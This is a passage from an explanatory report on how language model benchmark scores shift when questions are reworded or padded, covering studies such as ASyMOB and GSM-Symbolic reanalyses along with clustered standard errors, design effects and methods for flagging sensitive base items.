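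Faulty paraphrases also explain part of the tail. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4 per cent of the GSM8K pairs they read. If the remaining 7.6 per cent were all faulty and spread at random, about half the problems would have had at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The share of problems on which the majority verdict differed from the original verdict hardly changed for LLaMA-3 8B, from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent, but it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. As they conclude, the overall pattern holds under the stricter filter, but a third to a half of these mismatches disappeared for the strongest models, so an apparently sensitive item is more likely to be a badly reworded one when the model is better.

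Typing errors produce similar results with less risk of changing a question's meaning. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested French questions with apostrophes removed, accents removed, or letters replaced by neighbouring ones on a French keyboard. The heavier setting altered 5 per cent of the words when removing apostrophes and 10 per cent for the other two changes, and six models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points of accuracy.

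Yu and colleagues then took the questions that each model had originally answered correctly and sorted them into quarters by margin, which is the probability the model gave its chosen option minus the probability it gave the runner-up. In all six models, changes from right to wrong were most common in the quarter with the smallest margins. They were much rarer in the other quarters, although the smallest model also had a noticeable number in the second quarter.

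This is partly arithmetic, because a small change in probability is enough to switch a model's answer when its top two answers are close. But the result rules out an even spread of errors across base items, and sampling noise can't be the cause, because the probabilities were read directly from the models.

### Whether models share their sensitive items

Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the same items are sensitive for every model. For each pair of models, they correlated the changes Δᵢ across questions, and the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. This suggests that a designer can't find the sensitive items once and fix or flag them for good.

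They also compared the lists of the 50 most degraded MMLU-Pro questions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 50 out of 500 would share about five questions and have an index of 0.05. The average index was 0.09, which corresponds to about eight shared questions. The average was the same for the lists of most improved questions.

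Noise lowers correlations, so it could have hidden a real one between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured on one half of a model's answers correlated with those measured on the other half at 0.73 on average. With measurements that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

They also ran small open models and read their probabilities directly, which removes sampling noise. Correlations between the OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families were again near zero. Even between a Gemma base model and its instruction-tuned version, the correlation was only 0.01. A list of sensitive items may therefore go out of date when the developer updates the model.

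This argument is incomplete because all these comparisons use the signed change, which shows only whether the same questions move in the same direction. Two models could both be sensitive to the rewording of a question, with one improving and the other getting worse. Across many such questions, the correlation would be near zero even though the models shared their sensitive items. Ruling this out would require comparing the sizes of the changes between models, ignoring direction.

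Zhang and colleagues looked separately at what predicts the size and the direction of the changes in GPT-5.4. Ambiguity was the obvious candidate, so they scored each question from 0 to 3 by how many of three language models flagged it as seeming to have several readings or too little information. The score had almost no correlation with either size or direction. The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so they may have missed subtle ambiguities, but a strong link should still have shown up.

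The model's own uncertainty, measured as the variance of the right-or-wrong marks without filler, *s*ᵢ₀(1 − *s*ᵢ₀), was a better predictor of the squared change. The correlation was 0.66 at first, but both quantities came from the same answers and so shared the same random noise. With separate answers for each, the correlation fell to 0.21, when noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the filler would help or hurt. Two models that tend to be uncertain about the same questions may therefore share some sensitive items, but the filler may change their scores on those items in different directions.

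### Seeds that are hard for everyone, and seeds that trip one model

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), a mathematics benchmark with far more variants per item, shows both shared and private weaknesses. It contains 35,368 variants built from 100 base items, which the paper calls "seeds", with between 195 and 483 variants per seed. The seeds cover integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions. Most variants come from three kinds of change. A symbolic variant adds letters, so that the integral of *x*²*e*ˣ becomes the integral of *x*²*e*ᶠˣ with an unknown constant *F*. A numeric variant replaces those letters with numbers. An equivalence variant inserts expressions that equal 1, such as sin²*θ* + cos²*θ*. Only the last kind always keeps the original answer, so new answers are computed for the other two.

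Average success fell from 74.6 per cent on the seeds to 46.8 per cent on the full set. Shalyt and colleagues plotted each model's success on each seed, averaged over all of the seed's variants. Some seeds were difficult for nearly every model. In a few cases, one model did far worse on a seed than the other models' results suggested. Certain models, including some outside the top group, solved some seeds almost perfectly under every kind of change. Shalyt and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

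The plot averages over variants, so it can't distinguish seeds that are hard from seeds that are sensitive to changes. The shared difficulties in *ASyMOB* are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because the same items can be hard for different models even if the items sensitive to changes vary from model to model.

Shalyt and colleagues estimated how often a model should solve each variant, based on the other models' success on that variant and the model's overall strength. For each seed, they then added up how far the model exceeded or fell short of those estimates. The total reflects a strength or weakness particular to that model on that seed.

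These remainders were consistent across kinds of change. The median correlation was 0.78 between symbolic and numeric variants, and 0.73 between numeric variants and a separate group with random two- and three-digit numbers. So when a model does unexpectedly badly on a seed with letters added, it usually does badly on the same seed with numbers added. The correlations between the variants and the original seeds were only 0.30 to 0.43. Part of that gap must be noise, since each model attempted each original seed once and its variants hundreds of times, but it suggests that performance on the original wording predicts performance on the variants poorly.

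The filler experiments support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Zhang and colleagues compared pseudo-words with random tokens, web pages and earlier questions with their answers. The changes in GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.37 on average between types of filler. The correlation was 0.70 for a small open model without sampling noise. Ten tokens of filler were enough to cause some instability, but mostly on different questions from those that 10,000 tokens affected (the correlation was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5). Testing with one kind of perturbation at one strength will therefore find only some of a model's sensitive items.

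For each seed in *ASyMOB*, Shalyt and colleagues measured how much a model's success varied across the random-number variants. They found no correlation in this variation between models and inferred that a perturbation has a similar effect whatever the seed. That inference is hard to accept, because the lack of correlation shows only that models don't share their unstable seeds. Each model could still have several of its own, as the consistent remainders suggest.

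### Whether mastering a task removes the tail

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that sensitivity results mostly from difficulty and fades once a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that combined two wordings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (including no noise) and two temperatures. They called a model robust on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed.

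Accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in this measure of robustness. Robustness was lowest on GPQA, where average accuracy was 45 per cent. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent and robustness was 81 to 94 per cent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness needs less separate attention from researchers, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

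The tail is thinner in the IMDB results but still there, with between 6 and 19 of the 100 reviews receiving more than one answer, depending on the model. The remaining errors are also highly concentrated. A model with 97 per cent accuracy makes 72 errors in 2,400 answers (100 reviews under 24 configurations). If those errors fell at random, about 52 reviews would have at least one error, and only 48 would be fully consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this kind of baseline to show that models are more robust than they would be if errors were random. But at a fixed accuracy, a model can be more robust than the baseline only if its errors fall on fewer reviews, so their evidence for robustness is also evidence for concentration. Their plots of how much each example's score varies have a long tail where accuracy is high and a flatter shape where it is low.

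The experiment is also a limited test of rewording, because it used only two wordings, which differed in their instructions but not their examples. Temperatures above zero add sampling noise, which probably makes the models look less consistent than they are.

Much of the 92.4 per cent must come from differences between datasets, because average accuracy ranges from 45 to 97 per cent across datasets and varies much less between models on the easier ones. Within a dataset, accuracy predicts consistency less well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of the examples and the smaller on 56 per cent.

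Other results support the general trend. In the GSM8K table above, conflicts become rarer as accuracy rises. In *ASyMOB*, DeepSeek-R1 solved 94 per cent of the seeds and 78.3 per cent of the full set, while the small model Gemma-3n solved 50 per cent and 12.0 per cent. A model can also be stable because it almost never answers correctly. LLaMA-3.1 8B got 0.9 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right and gave conflicting results on 4.2 per cent of them, mostly because it nearly always declined to answer.

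The clearest exceptions come from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B on MMLU before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose from 58.5 to 78.5 per cent, but the loss in the worst tenth also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and the loss in the worst tenth rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points. Higher accuracy on a task doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in the worst tenth, at least for this kind of disturbance.

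Letting a model reason before it answers helps more reliably. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, the loss in the worst tenth on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, where the answer depends on recalling a fact, it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. GPT-5.4 improved sharply between no reasoning and low reasoning effort, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce its worst-tail loss further. At high effort it got 89.5 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions right without filler, but its accuracy on some questions still fell badly when the filler was added.

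## How a few base items can dominate a score

Writing 20 variants of each of 50 base items produces 1,000 questions, but they give less evidence than 1,000 separate questions would. A model that fails one variant of a sensitive item will probably fail others, so another variant of that item adds less information than a new base item would. A designer who ignores this will greatly overestimate the score's precision.

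### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that someone might have written. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole population. The score's standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the true figure, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

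With reworded questions the sampling has two stages. The designer picks *N* base items, then *m* variants of each. The variance of the mean error rate is

*B*/*N* + *W*/(*N* × *m*),

and the standard error is its square root. *B* is the between-item variance, which measures how much the true item error rates differ from one another. *W* is the within-item variance, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the base items. Extra variants shrink only the *W* term, while extra base items shrink both.

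The naive calculation treats all the variants as independent and gives (*B* + *W*)/(*N* × *m*). The correct variance divided by the naive one is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. It simplifies to

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ = *B*/(*B* + *W*).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between base items. If ρ is 0, the variants behave like independent questions. If ρ is 1, all variants of an item get the same mark, so twenty variants provide no more information than one.

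The effective sample size is the number of variants divided by the design effect. Even a weak correlation between variants of the same item reduces it a lot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 variants per item and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so 1,000 variants are equivalent to about 290 independent questions.

### Fifty items, two of them bad

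Suppose a model has a true error rate of 2 per cent on 48 of the 50 base items and 95 per cent on the other two. Its mean error rate is (48 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.95)/50, or 5.7 per cent. In 1,000 variants we would expect 57 errors, and 38 of them, about two thirds, would come from those two items.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between-item variance, *B* | Average squared distance of the item error rates from 0.0572 | 0.0332 |
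| Within-item variance, *W* | (48 × 0.0196 + 2 × 0.0475)/50 | 0.0207 |
| Naive standard error | √(0.0539/1,000) | 0.7 points |
| Clustered standard error | √(0.0332/50 + 0.0207/1,000) | 2.6 points |
| Intraclass correlation, ρ | 0.0332/0.0539 | 0.62 |
| Design effect | 1 + 19 × 0.62 | 12.7 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000/12.7 | About 80 |

The naive interval runs from 4.3 to 7.2 per cent, and the clustered one from 0.6 to 10.8.

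The larger standard error reflects luck in the choice of base items. Suppose 4 per cent of all the items the designer could have written are sensitive in this way. A random sample of fifty items will then contain two sensitive ones on average, but the number will vary from sample to sample.

| Sensitive items among the 50 | Chance | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2.0% |
| One | 27% | 3.9% |
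| Two | 28% | 5.7% |
| Three | 18% | 7.6% |
| Four or more | 14% | 9.4% or more |

Two designers could follow the same procedure and publish error rates of 2 and 8 per cent for the same model. They would learn little about why the rates differ if they wrote more variants of the items they had already chosen.

### Leaving out one item at a time

A simple check is to recompute the score 50 times, leaving out a different base item each time. Removing an ordinary item barely changes the error rate, from 5.7 to 5.8 per cent. Removing one of the two sensitive items lowers it to 3.9 per cent, and removing both lowers it to 2.0 per cent.

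These recalculated scores also give the standard error, by a method called the jackknife. The designer squares the 50 changes from the full score, adds the squares, multiplies the sum by 49/50 and takes the square root. The result is again 2.6 points, nearly all of it from the two large changes.

It makes sense to publish the leave-one-out range next to the score. "5.7 per cent, or 2.0 without two items" is much more informative than either number alone, and readers can understand it without knowing any statistics. The two items may be the most useful ones in the benchmark, so their effect on the score is not enough reason to remove them.

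### Calculating the clustered standard error from marks

In practice the designer has only the marks and doesn't know the true error rates. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error, a method borrowed from the social sciences, needs nothing else. For each base item *c*, let *D*_c be the sum of its marks' deviations from the overall mean. With *n* variants in total,

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *D*_c²).

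The formula adds the deviations within an item before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. If the marks within an item are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the naive standard error.

If the model in the example makes 57 errors, spread as in the table below, the average is 1.14 errors per item. *D*_c is therefore the item's number of errors minus 1.14.

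| Base items | Errors on each | *D*_c | Total of *D*_c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | −1.14 | 37.7 |
| 19 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 19 | 17.86 | 638.0 |

The total is 676. Its square root is 26, and dividing that by 1,000 gives 0.026, or 2.6 points. The two sensitive items contribute 94 per cent of the total. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does such calculations for language model evaluations.

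When a few rare items cause most of the errors, however, the clustered standard error can be small just because the sample contains none of them. In the 13 per cent of cases where chance leaves every sensitive item out of the benchmark, the designer would find an error rate of about 2.0 per cent and a clustered standard error of about 0.4 points. The resulting interval, from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent, would miss the true figure of 5.7 per cent.

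*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes a similar point about safety tests, where clustering raises the chance of observing no failures. It also warns against using the effective sample size in the formula for an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. It recommends modeling the dependence directly, such as with a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies between clusters.

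### More variants or more base items

The designer can also use the variance formula to decide how to allocate a fixed budget. The next table keeps the same mixture of items, 4 per cent of them sensitive, and changes only the numbers.

| Base items | Variants of each | Total | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 3.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 2.7 | 72 |
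| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 79 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 81 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 289 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1,000 |

With 50 base items, the effective sample size can't exceed *N*/ρ, or about 81. Going from 20 variants per item to 100 requires 4,000 more answers and adds almost no precision, whereas spreading the original 1,000 answers over 200 base items roughly halves the standard error. But with only one variant per item, the designer couldn't tell a sensitive item from an ordinary one that happened to fail. If base items are easy to write, about 200 items with five variants each seems a better compromise than 50 with 20.

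Repeating exactly the same question has the same limit. Miller works out a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs add even less information at temperature 0, because the answers hardly vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each model 30 times on each of 225 short scenarios at that setting. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small, so the analysis first averages the runs for each scenario.

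Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. A true-or-false question that a model gets right 60 per cent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40 per cent of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This turns the sampling noise into differences between questions, which asking each question repeatedly can't reduce.

### The fallacy of treating test items as fixed

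A benchmark score can also be read as describing the model's performance on only the particular items in the benchmark. *B* is then irrelevant, and the standard error in the worked example is √(0.0207/1,000), or 0.5 points, which accounts only for the choice of variants. The naive figure of 0.7 points is wrong on this reading too.

Most published claims that a model loses accuracy when questions are reworded are about questions in general, but the items tested are only a sample. Ignoring this is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to language models and retells a thought experiment that he took from Coleman.

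An experimenter wants to show that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs. He tests many people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each has good evidence about his own word list. Testing more people would make both more confident, but it wouldn't settle whether people do better with nouns in general, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of words.

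The fallacy can affect templates as well as base items. If a designer applies the same 20 templates to each of 50 base items, one clumsy template can add errors to all 50. Clustering by base item doesn't account for this, so a claim about rewording in general also needs a varied set of templates.

### How large the correction is in real benchmarks

The size of the correction depends heavily on the benchmark. Miller measured it with Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, a reading test with several questions per passage, and 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, another reading test.

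MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provide roughly as much information as 700 independent ones. Translations of a problem are fairly similar to reworded versions of it.

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used templates to turn 118 expert rules for diagnosing faults in industrial equipment into a benchmark with 5,180 questions of the main type, about 44 per rule. Questions from the same rule are related but can differ in their conditions and answer options, so they are not pure rewordings. Confidence intervals calculated with the rule as the unit were on average 3.2 times as wide as those calculated as if each question were independent.

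De Silva and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130, which don't fit their other results. With a correlation that high, models would get nearly every rule entirely right or entirely wrong, but they did so in only 7.3 per cent of rule and model combinations. The ratio of 3.2 implies a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample of around 500, which is still a tenth of the nominal number.

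Base items with more variants also distort the overall average because they count for more. Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.4 per cent of the DiagnosticIQ questions right, but 75.9 per cent when each rule counted equally. Averaging within each base item first, then across base items, avoids this problem.

### Comparing two models

To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores on each question and applying the clustered standard error formula to the differences. This removes the effect of difficulty that the models share. How much it helps depends on whether the same items are sensitive for both models.

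Suppose the model from the worked example is compared with a slightly weaker one, which has an error rate of 4 per cent on its ordinary items and 95 per cent on two sensitive ones. The weaker model's overall error rate is 1.9 points higher than the first model's. If both models fail on the same two items, those items cancel out and the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the gap is probably real. If the weaker model's sensitive items are a different pair, the standard error is about 3.8 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that models share their sensitive items, so designers have little reason to expect them to cancel out.

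In *DiagnosticIQ*, clustering affects the comparison of the top two models. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for these two models was 0.15 when every question counted as independent and 0.51 when questions were clustered by rule.

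De Silva and colleagues also calculated ratings from wins and losses on individual questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 led by about 30 points. Its confidence interval overlapped only slightly with Gemini 3.1 Pro's and not at all with GPT-5.4's. But they estimated these intervals by resampling questions instead of rules, and they acknowledge that the ratings rank the models without reliably distinguishing them.

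### Testing GSM-Symbolic again

GSM-Symbolic has 100 base items with 50 variants each, and its main result was that most models do worse on the variants. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested the published averages for significance. They had no results for individual questions, so they had to assume that a model was equally likely to solve every question. Of the 25 models, only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

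Two of those four, Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8b, are among the base models with the apparent copying error in their published figures. That error may well explain their significant results.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the benchmark, which gave them a score for every question. They tested 20 of the original 25 models, leaving out the four from OpenAI and one that they couldn't get to run. Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points on the variants, compared with 24.4 in the original paper. Llama-3-8b lost 7.6 points, whereas it gained 13.6 in the original paper.

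For each model they fitted a mixed model, a regression that combines effects common to all the data with effects that vary from group to group:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*_t.

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so *b* measures the effect of rewording. The random effect *u*_t gives each template *t* its own level of difficulty. It links an original to its 50 variants and treats the 100 templates as a sample, which avoids the fixed-effect fallacy.

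To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the regression on all the questions from those templates. They did this 2,000 times for each model. The regression assumes that rewording has the same effect on the log-odds for every template, and sensitive items violate that assumption. Resampling whole templates shows how much the result depends on these items, because some resamples leave them out and others include them several times.

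### A significant change in eight models out of twenty

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the change was significant for only eight. The table gives their results. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer on a variant are half those on the original. The last two columns adjust for the size of the numbers in the questions.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | p-value | Adjusted odds ratio | Adjusted p-value |
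|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
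| Gemma-7b-it | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

With 20 tests at the 0.05 level, about one would be significant by chance even if rewording had no effect. Only the result for Phi-2 remained significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests.

While checking why some regressions had failed to converge, Długosz and colleagues counted the templates on which a model's accuracy on the original differed from its accuracy on the variants by more than 80 points. Each model had between two and ten. These are extreme cases of sensitive base items, and each one shifts the overall difference by at least 0.8 points. Gemma-2-9b had eight. If it solved the original and failed most of the variants in all eight cases, they would account for at least 6.4 of its 7.9-point drop. The count also includes templates on which a model did better on the variants, so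 the real contribution may be smaller.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that one published template couldn't generate the question it was based on. That question has a total of 62 toys and an answer of 14, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. Using separate addition tests, they estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

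Długosz and colleagues checked the whole dataset and found that the variants generally used larger numbers than the originals. The two cumulative distributions differed by up to 12 percentage points, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range didn't increase significantly. The reported p-value for the shift, below 0.001, is too small because the test treats every number as independent, even though the variants of a template all draw from the same ranges. But the shift itself is easy to believe, since Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the ranges on purpose to get enough variants.

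The adjusted columns come from a second regression that includes the size of the numbers in each question, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits. In that regression, the effect of rewording was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Adjusting for larger numbers doesn't remove the whole drop in those four models. It removes about half of the effect on the log-odds scale for Phi-3.5-mini and less than a fifth for Gemma-2b, where the p-value only moves from just below 0.05 to just above it. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the effect gets slightly larger.

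Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a short computer program. Five of the models showed no significant drop with any of these prompts. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants under both ordinary-language prompts, but not when it wrote programs, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty.

The other seven results are harder to interpret. The eight models were in this test because their drops had been significant the first time, and effects selected that way tend to shrink when measured again, even if nothing else changes. Some drops that were no longer significant were still sizeable, such as 5.5 points for Gemma-2-9b with one of the ordinary-language prompts.

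### What the re-evaluation leaves open

All 20 models are open and have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and none is recent, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The results also don't cover the questions with irrelevant clauses, where the original study found much larger drops. Ivanova and colleagues found those drops to be significant for every model.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence that rewording does no harm. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is compatible with a severe loss or a moderate gain. Nineteen of 20 models did worse after rewording, which suggests a real effect, but they all answered the same 100 base items and many belong to the same families, so their results are far from independent. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven less closely related models, they found what they called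 weak evidence of a general decline.

The main objection to Mirzadeh and colleagues' study is therefore that its data can't support strong claims about individual models. Supporting such claims would take more base items. Writing more than 50 variants per template wouldn't have helped much, because the comparison also depends on a single answer to each of the 100 original questions.

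## Finding the sensitive base items

If two base items in a benchmark of 50 fail almost every variant, leaving out one item at a time is enough to find them. This is harder with 500 items and noisy answers, because some ordinary items will fail several variants by chance. The designer therefore has to measure how much the answers vary when the same wording is repeated, compare results on each item's variants with results on its original wording, and retest the suspicious items.

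### Four numbers for each base item

The designer starts by running the original prompt many times, say 20, at the temperature the benchmark will use. These repeats measure the sampling noise. Next come the variants, here 20 of them with one answer each. The designer then computes four numbers for each base item:

- the original error rate, which is the share of repeats that the model gets wrong
- the reworded error rate, which is the same as the item error rate
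- the reworded rate minus the original rate
- the variance across variants, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the reworded error rate.

Here are six invented items.

| Item | Repeats wrong | Variants wrong | Difference (points) | Variance | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +5 | 0.0475 | Ordinary |
| B | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | +95 | 0.0475 | Original-only |
| C | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0.0475 | Hard |
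| D | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | +45 | 0.25 | Unstable |
| E | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.25 | Uncertain in any wording |
| F | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | −90 | 0.0475 | Possibly a flawed original |

Sorting by variance puts D and E at the top but misses B, the original-only item. If the model failed all 20 variants of B, B's variance would be 0. Sorting by the absolute difference puts B first, followed by F and D.

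Item E is the reason for repeating the original prompt. A designer who ran it only once would have a 50% chance of seeing a correct answer, which would make E look just like D.

An item can fail ten of its 20 variants because ten wordings always fail or because every wording fails half the time, and the four numbers don't show which. The designer has to run each variant several times to find out. If the wording decides the result, each variant will give the same result on every run.

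### How many items look sensitive by chance

Suppose that no item is sensitive, and that the model gets each variant wrong with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance of exactly *k* errors in 20 variants is then C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* variants from 20. Adding these chances for every *k* high enough to make an item look sensitive, then multiplying by the number of items, gives the expected number of items that will look sensitive by chance.

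| Errors in 20 variants | Chance for one item | Expected among 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 38 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 8 |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 1.3 |
| 6 or more | 0.03% | 0.2 |

A designer who flags every item with at least four errors should expect about eight false flags. If the benchmark has eight truly sensitive items and the designer flags them all, about half the flagged items will be false flags.

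Real benchmarks will usually produce more false flags than this, because ordinary items differ in difficulty. If the model's error rate is 2 per cent on half of the items and 8 per cent on the other half, the average is still 5 per cent, but about 18 items will have four or more errors, and about one will have six or more.

A broken template has a larger effect. If one of the 20 templates makes every item fail, each item starts with one error and needs only three more from the other 19 variants to reach four. About 33 of 500 items do, so it's worth checking each template's error rate before looking at the items.

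The table also assumes that the designer knows the normal error rate. If the designer has to estimate it from repeats of the original wording, stronger evidence is needed, because that estimate is uncertain too. For example, an item might have no errors in 20 repeats and four errors in 20 variants. If the four errors were spread at random among the 40 answers, all four would fall on variants 5.3 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. Bonferroni's correction for multiple tests, the strictest in common use, divides 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 500 items, the threshold becomes 0.01 per cent, and an item with no errors in its repeats would need at least 11 errors among its variants to pass.

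### Confirming on fresh variants

Flagging the items with the highest error rates also overstates those rates. In the example where every item has a true error rate of 5 per cent, the eight flagged items would show an average rate of about 21 per cent, then about 5 per cent on 20 fresh variants each. The measured rates of truly sensitive items can fall too, since some of them were flagged partly by chance. The designer should therefore estimate an item's error rate from the second round only, as Zhang and colleagues did with the second half of their answers.

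A second round also allows a more lenient threshold in the first round. The table shows how often each of three rules would flag an item, depending on the item's true error rate.

| True error rate | At least 6 errors in one round | At least 4 errors in one round | At least 4 errors in each of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 35% |
| 40% | 87% | 98% | 97% |

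Two rounds with a threshold of four errors produce about as few false flags as one round with a threshold of six, and they catch more of the moderately sensitive items. The first round needs 10,000 answers for 500 items, and if it flags 30 of them, the second needs only 600 more.

The second round should use new variants. At temperature 0, rerunning the old ones mostly reproduces the old answers, including the unlucky ones. Rerunning them at a higher temperature tests for sampling noise but can't show whether the item is sensitive to rewording in general or only to the few wordings in the first batch. A variant with a wrong answer key will also fail on every rerun.

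### Pulling noisy rates towards the mean

Another way to deal with lucky and unlucky items is to estimate all the error rates together, in a hierarchical model. Such a model treats the true item error rates as draws from a common distribution, and moves each observed rate towards the overall mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In its simplest form,

adjusted rate = mean + *w* × (observed rate − mean), with *w* = *B*/(*B* + *W*/*m*).

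*B* and *W* are the between-item and within-item variances from the standard error calculation, and *m* is the number of variants of the item. *w* is close to 1 when items truly differ a lot, which leaves the observed rates almost unchanged, and close to 0 when most of the spread is noise.

Suppose the mean error rate is 5 per cent and the true rates typically lie about 5 percentage points from it. Then *B* is 0.0025, *W* is 0.045, and with 20 variants *w* is 0.53. An item with four errors in 20 has an observed rate of 20 per cent and an adjusted rate of 12.9 per cent.

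When every item has the same number of variants, this adjustment doesn't change their order. It matters more when the numbers differ, for example because the designer discarded faulty variants. An item with two errors in four variants has a higher observed error rate (50 per cent) than one with eight errors in 20 (40 per cent). The adjustment reverses their order, lowering the first rate to 13 per cent and the second to 23 per cent, because four variants are weak evidence.

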